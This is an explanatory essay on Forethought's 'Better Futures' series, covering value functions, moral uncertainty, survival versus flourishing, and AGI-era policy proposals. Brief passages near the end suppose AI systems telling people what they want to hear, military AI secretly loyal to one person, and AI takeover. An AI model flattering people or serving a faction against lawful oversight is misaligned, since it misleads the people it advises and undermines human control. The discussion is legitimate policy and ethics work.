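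He also considers letting bads add up without limit, but thinks the consequences are no better. A guaranteed billion galaxies of suffering could then be preferable to a billion billion galaxies of bliss with an unimaginably small chance of a vast number of slightly unhappy lives. Another variant treats all bad experiences as one type, for people who doubt that many different tortures are worse than the same torture repeated. But then pain of any kind would make further pain of every other kind count for less, so this variant seems to increase the number of cases in which additional suffering matters little.

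Elliott Thornley's objection, which concerns the good side, is that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people's lives worse and nobody's better. Ranking Variety higher therefore violates the *Pareto* principle, on which a world is better if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. MacAskill keeps a restricted version, which applies only between worlds where each person's type of life or experience stays the same.

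His first reply to Thornley is that the value of variety lies in the pattern of the whole world and is not meant as a benefit to anyone in particular. A strict Pareto principle would also rule out any intrinsic value in art, knowledge or the natural environment. So the Saturation View isn't the only view that violates the principle, but this won't persuade someone who thinks that only benefits to individuals matter.

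The other reply appeals to choices within a single life. MacAskill thinks most people would choose a long life full of different wonderful experiences over one perfect moment repeated forever, even if they could never get bored. Some moments in the varied life are worse than they could have been, but the life as a whole is better. If the boundaries between people have no deep moral importance, as many utilitarians believe, the same reasoning applies across lives. Paolo Lammens, another commenter on the announcement, doubts that anyone can really imagine endless repetition without boredom, and suspects that people prefer variety because they can't. If Lammens is right, the argument from a single life is much weaker.

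Readers have also questioned the limit. One commenter on Forethought's newsletter summary, *The Saturation View*, asks why the value of similar lives should approach a ceiling instead of growing forever but ever more slowly, as a logarithm does. A reader on another forum suggests that ever more complex minds could have endlessly many distinct experiences, which would keep adding value without saturation. The draft's formula excludes this by making the total contribution of all types finite. MacAskill's independent reason for a ceiling is that there is only so much valuable experience to explore, which the second reader disputes.

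## How should someone unsure between these views set priorities for a world with AGI?

Every view in the last two sections has consequences that are hard to accept, so it makes sense to give several of them some credence. To choose between actions, a person then needs an *intertheoretic comparison*, a way of putting the stakes of different moral views on one scale.

Baker's *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (2024) considers someone who could lie to avoid some trivial social awkwardness. They have one-third credence in Kantian ethics, which forbids lying, and two-thirds in classical utilitarianism. Suppose honesty scores 10 and lying −100 on the Kantian view, while honesty scores 1 and lying 2 on the utilitarian one. The expected score is 4 for honesty and −32 for lying, so this person should be honest, even though they think lying is probably right. But the comparison is valid only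 if a point means the same on both views, and neither view implies that it does.

### Two options on three scales

Forethought's essay imagines someone who divides their credence equally between three utilitarian views. The values are illustrative:

| View | Worst feasible future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Bounded above and below | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
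| Bounded above only | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

This person has two options:

| | Eutopia | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Upside-focused | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

The simplest scale treats the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally large on every view, so the numbers can be averaged without adjustment. A second scale matches the views in pairs. The unbounded view and the view bounded only above both count bads linearly, so the worst future should be equally bad on both, which requires multiplying the unbounded view's numbers by 10,000. The two bounded views have the same limit on goods, so their numbers don't change.

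The scores below are calculated from the two tables, using the value of the best feasible future for eutopia and the value of the worst for dystopia.

| | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gap: safety | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Equal gap: upside | 0.60 | 0.60 | −999.3 | −333 |
| Matched pairs: safety | 501 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 167 |
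| Matched pairs: upside | 6,000 | 0.60 | −999.3 | 1,667 |

The upside option is far worse than extinction on the first scale, but it beats the safety option by about ten to one on the second.

A third method, *variance normalisation*, starts from a prior probability distribution over outcomes and rescales each view's numbers to have the same variance. Moorhouse and MacAskill report a near-tie, with the safety option slightly ahead, but the winner depends on the prior. If all four outcomes in the table are equally likely, the upside option wins by 0.46 to 0.35. If dystopia has a 1% chance and the other three share the rest equally, the safety option wins by 0.59 to 0.51.

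The scale also determines whether this person's combined view is fussy about common-sense utopia. With equal gaps, common-sense utopia is worth 0.53 of the best feasible future, so it barely counts as mostly great. With matched pairs, it is worth about 0.00026.

### Which scale is fairest?

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the equal-gap scale with an argument from the history of astronomy. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the part of the universe we can affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. On the equal-gap scale, the best feasible future is always worth 1, however big it is. So on an unbounded view, a benefit of known size, such as saving a city, would be worth less than a billionth of what it was before. Someone unsure between views would practically ignore the unbounded one when deciding whether to save the city. It seems absurd that learning the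 universe is bigger should have this effect.

The argument counts against any scale that uses the best or worst feasible future as a fixed point. Variance normalisation avoids the problem only if the prior stays the same after the discovery. If the prior expands to include much larger futures, the variance grows and the city's value on the normalised scale shrinks again.

"No Easy Eutopia" treats variance normalisation and matched pairs as the most plausible methods. Under both, the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is larger on the unbounded view than on either bounded one. The paper concludes that unbounded views should, if anything, count for more, at least in choices between options that are all better than extinction. A person who follows either method would then be fussy even with substantial credence in easygoing views. The paper calls the subject "very thorny" and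 draws this conclusion tentatively.

Both methods have a serious drawback. With matched pairs, an unbounded view can dominate at very low credence. If the only other candidate is the view bounded above and below, a credence of one in 30,000 in the unbounded view is enough to favour the upside option. Baker argues that this fanaticism is a general problem for averaging across moral theories. Bounded theories don't solve it, because anyone with some credence in an unbounded theory still has to include it in the average. Variance normalisation avoids the fanaticism, but Baker thinks it isn't worth it, because the method makes decisions insensitive to how much is at stake on each theory. Baker takes this as a reason to prefer accounts of moral uncertainty that don't have the problem.

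A footnote in "No Easy Eutopia" gives an argument that counts against the essay's conclusion. In this argument, a delegate for each view bargains over influence before anyone knows what the world is like. The delegate for an unbounded view would care most about worlds where people could create far more value than is possible in ours, perhaps infinitely more, and would gladly give up influence in a world like ours to gain influence in those. Unbounded views should then have very little influence on what we do.

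### Surviving and flourishing

The *Better Futures* model multiplies the chance of surviving, S, by the value achieved given survival, F. With the earlier figures of 80% and 10%, perfecting S would add 0.02 and perfecting F would add 0.72, which is 36 times as much. On an easygoing view F might be 80% too, and perfecting either factor would add 0.16. In general, the ratio of the two gains is

S(1 − F) / (F(1 − S)).

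A person who is unsure between views can't just average their estimates of F, because that assumes the equal-gap scale, on which the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is the same size on every view. Suppose S is 80%, and someone has equal credence in an easygoing view with F at 80% and a fussy view with F at 1%. Averaging gives an F of about 40%, so raising F to 100% gains about six times as much as raising S to 100%. If the gap is instead 10,000 times larger on the fussy view, the ratio is about 390. Giving unbounded views extra weight therefore makes the case for working on flourishing much stronger, but there is still a case without it.

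In a supplement to the series, MacAskill and Philip Trammell add that preventing a catastrophe is probably worth less than it looks. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. The average F is 10%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, so the expected F falls to 1.9%. They acknowledge a possible counterargument. If computers can in principle do far more with the same number of operations than they do now, AI takeover is more likely, but the future could also be more valuable if takeover is prevented.

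What counts as surviving also depends on the value function. MacAskill and Trammell define surviving as avoiding anything this century that practically guarantees a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero value. On the unbounded view in the table, common-sense utopia is worth 0.01%, so a world permanently locked into it would count as a failure to survive, as extinction would.

Priorities depend on neglectedness and tractability as well as scale. MacAskill and Trammell guess that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival, but think that if the case for it fails, the reason is probably tractability. Progress on questions like AI rights might be hard without international regulation, and the work might not produce results before superintelligence arrives. For this reason, MacAskill claims only that the two kinds of work have broadly similar priority.

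### A narrow target isn't always an unlikely one

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that the expected value of the future could be well above zero even on a fussy view. Most people might come to accept the right moral view and act on it, or a minority might do so and trade with everyone else.

Trade works best between people with different kinds of value function. Suppose the majority would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia across the Milky Way, while a small minority are total utilitarians. If the minority gets all the other accessible galaxies, both groups get nearly everything they want. Two groups with linear views and different ideas of the best use of matter have much less to offer each other, because both want the same galaxies. They would need to find a use they both value highly, such as a society of beings who are both blissful and wise.

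Threats could ruin such bargains. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extract resources from someone who does. If 1% of all resources go to carrying out threats and bads count as much as goods, the future loses only about two percentage points of its value. If bads count 100 times as much as goods, the future is worse than extinction.

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider what trade would achieve on each kind of view. If people carry out threats on a small but meaningful scale, a mostly-great future seems likely only if the view is bounded, aggregates goods and bads jointly, and doesn't weigh bads heavily. It is unlikely with separate aggregation and uncertain at best on unbounded views. If people can prevent such threats, trade still falls short of a mostly-great future only on the linear views. Moorhouse and MacAskill end up more optimistic than the narrow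 target alone would suggest, but they don't think they have shown that a mostly-great future is likely.

### What the series proposes

In *How to Make the Future Better*, part of Forethought's series, MacAskill proposes actions to take before and during the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He thinks AGI could cause very rapid technological progress and that decisions made then might last indefinitely, for instance because AI systems enforce them. He warns that many of his ideas may be misguided or harmful.

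One proposal is to give AI systems good values as well as making them accept human correction. An AI adviser with good values might push back when a politician asks for something selfish. If AI took over, its values would affect how it used the resources it controlled. MacAskill would like AI systems to be morally uncertain and to try to do what is good, whatever that turns out to be. He expects companies to resist this because they want predictable products. He also accepts that it could conflict with keeping AI under control.

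This proposal relies on AI being good at moral reasoning. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* in April 2026, Moorhouse said there is no strong reason why AI couldn't reason about morality as people do. But people disagree about what good moral reasoning looks like, which makes it hard to train. Moorhouse thinks it is reasonable to worry that AI will learn to tell people what they want to hear.

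The same worry affects when to pause AI development. One participant in the thread wanted a pause now, so that people could work on AI's competence at philosophy before relying on its advice. Another replied that a pause might be ten times as useful once AI can help with the work. The first answered that by then AI might be much better at persuading people than at philosophy.

MacAskill's second set of proposals aims to prevent small groups from using AI to seize control, for example through military systems secretly loyal to one person. Rules could require AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and several companies, rather than one, could supply military AI. He also wants better voting methods and AI tools that help people reason about moral questions.

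These actions matter on nearly every view, but especially on fussy ones. If nobody yet knows what the best future looks like, someone with a fussy view needs society to remain able to find out. Someone with an easygoing view needs moral discovery less, but still has reason to fear a dictator who ends a free and peaceful society.

Of these priorities, space governance depends most on the value function. MacAskill suggests delaying the settlement of other star systems, or requiring international agreement before anyone claims them. On a linear view, the rules for distant galaxies determine what happens to almost all possible value. If value has a low upper limit and goods and bads are aggregated separately, the extra galaxies add almost no good but could add a lot of bad, so the priority is to prevent cruelty there or not settle them at all. If goods and bads are instead aggregated jointly,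 how people use those galaxies hardly matters as long as the goods comfortably outweigh the bads.

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse agreed with a reader that binding space treaties probably wouldn't hold, but thought other policies might work. Moorhouse also didn't think space governance should be the next big cause in effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources.

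Rights for digital beings matter on a wider range of views. MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, and worries that companies will train AI systems not to ask for rights. On a view with separate aggregation of goods and bads, the urgent question is whether any of these beings suffer. On a linear view, it also matters a great deal whether contented digital workers could have had much better lives. But granting political rights too early could hand control of society to AI, so the series calls for early research and debate instead of a settled list of rights.

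Readers don't have to care about the distant future to support this work. Moorhouse said in the thread that longtermism, which gives great weight to the very long-run effects of our actions, rarely determines the choice between Forethought's topics, because those topics could matter enormously within our own lifetimes.

### If value is a product of many factors

The essay's informal case for a narrow target treats the value of the future as a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. A future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six such factors averages 0.78, but the product is only 0.021.

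In the essay's toy model, a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The expected value is 1/32, or about 0.03, and three-quarters of futures are worth less than about 0.034. The essay takes the 99.9th percentile, about 0.48, as the best feasible future in this model. Its usual benchmark, the 99.99th percentile, would be about 0.64. Only about 0.6% of futures are worth more than half of 0.64, so the model just meets the essay's illustrative 1% threshold for fussiness.

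The researcher Carl Shulman raised a problem with this kind of model in a comment on the essay's forum summary. If value depends on many factors, people will still get many of them wrong after a successful intervention. Raising the value of the future from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the optimum is a tenfold improvement, but the gain is tiny compared with that from reaching the optimum. Shulman therefore thinks more is at stake in worlds where better knowledge, bargaining and wealth lead people to get things right systematically. In those worlds, the most valuable action may be preventing a disruption, such as a permanent dictatorship by a human or an AI.

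MacAskill replied that Shulman is right if there are 100 factors, but may not be if there are five. In the toy model, perfecting one of the five raises the expected value from 1/32 to 1/16. People could also focus on worlds where society gets everything right except one thing, or improve many factors at once. If the five factors always have the same score, the expected value rises to 1/6, even though no factor's average score improves.

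Correlation is also a reason to let a single wise decision-maker decide everything, which conflicts with the series' warnings about concentrated power. MacAskill finds the argument intriguing but says it needs careful handling because centralised power has a terrible record.

MacAskill accepts Shulman's argument in cases where things go well because people converge on the right values. *Convergence and Compromise* uses similar reasoning against seeking power for oneself. Suppose nobody's values converge, and someone with a billionth of the world's power increases their share a hundredfold. In the essay's example, this raises the value of the future, as that person judges it, by about one part in a million. If values do converge, with S at 80% and F at 10%, raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 does just as much good, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think someone who devotes their life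 to this can raise it by more.

But MacAskill doesn't think the argument works where things go well because the right moral view is easygoing. Applying it there would require comparing the stakes on an easygoing view with those on a fussy one, and he thinks it would be "a big mistake" to do that by treating the gap between 0 and 100% as equal on both. His reply is only as strong as the case against treating the gaps as equal.

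### Futures worse than extinction

The factors in the toy model are never negative, so neither is their product. The series also concentrates on making good futures better. When a reader asked about negative futures in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse said that he and MacAskill left them out to keep the argument focused, not because they think such futures are very unlikely or worth ignoring.

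Leaving out dystopias can change the answer. In the two-option example, if extinction replaces the upside option's 10% chance of dystopia, that option's score on the equal-gap scale rises from −333 to 0.70, above the safety option's 0.53. The choice of scale then no longer reverses the ranking, so the first two scales ranked the options differently only because of that 10% chance of dystopia.

In unpublished draft work, MacAskill estimates that bads should get about 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods. He suspects that improving good futures is usually the higher priority, though he is far from certain. His reasons are that he expects people to miss opportunities for good more often than they create bads, and that risks of vast suffering are hard to reduce. If the expected value of F were negative, improving the chance of survival would make things worse, so the order of priorities depends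 heavily on these guesses.

Moorhouse also warned against reading a score near zero as a bleak future. A world worth 0.00001 of the best feasible future could still be far better than today's, and its joy and freedom would be real.

### Steady improvement

One reader in the thread accepted that the best futures are a narrow target but questioned the image of sailing to an island. The reader preferred to think of society as a ship already at sea, which people should improve so that it reliably reaches better waters. On the series' own analysis, people who aim for the island will probably miss it, so the reader asked why they shouldn't aim for a very good and stable society that is easier to reach.

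Moorhouse agreed that the island image is misleading in some ways, since life on the ship matters too. He also agreed that maximising the chance of a great future could be a bad strategy, for example if it meant centralising power and hoping that whoever held it made the right decisions. But asking whether an action makes great futures more likely can be a useful rule of thumb for increasing expected value. Moorhouse hopes that in practice the two approaches recommend similar things, such as preventing concentrations of power.

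The philosopher Gerald Gaus argues in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* that the nearest improvement sometimes lies in the opposite direction from the ideal. The safety and upside options conflict in this way, since the safety option almost guarantees common-sense utopia and the upside option gives it up for a large chance of something better.

Some of the conflict goes away if the good society can still change. MacAskill uses the word *viatopia* for a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. It would probably have very little existential risk, many moral outlooks and careful collective decisions. To keep options open, he suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. Similarly, the countries that founded Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements, started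 negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later.
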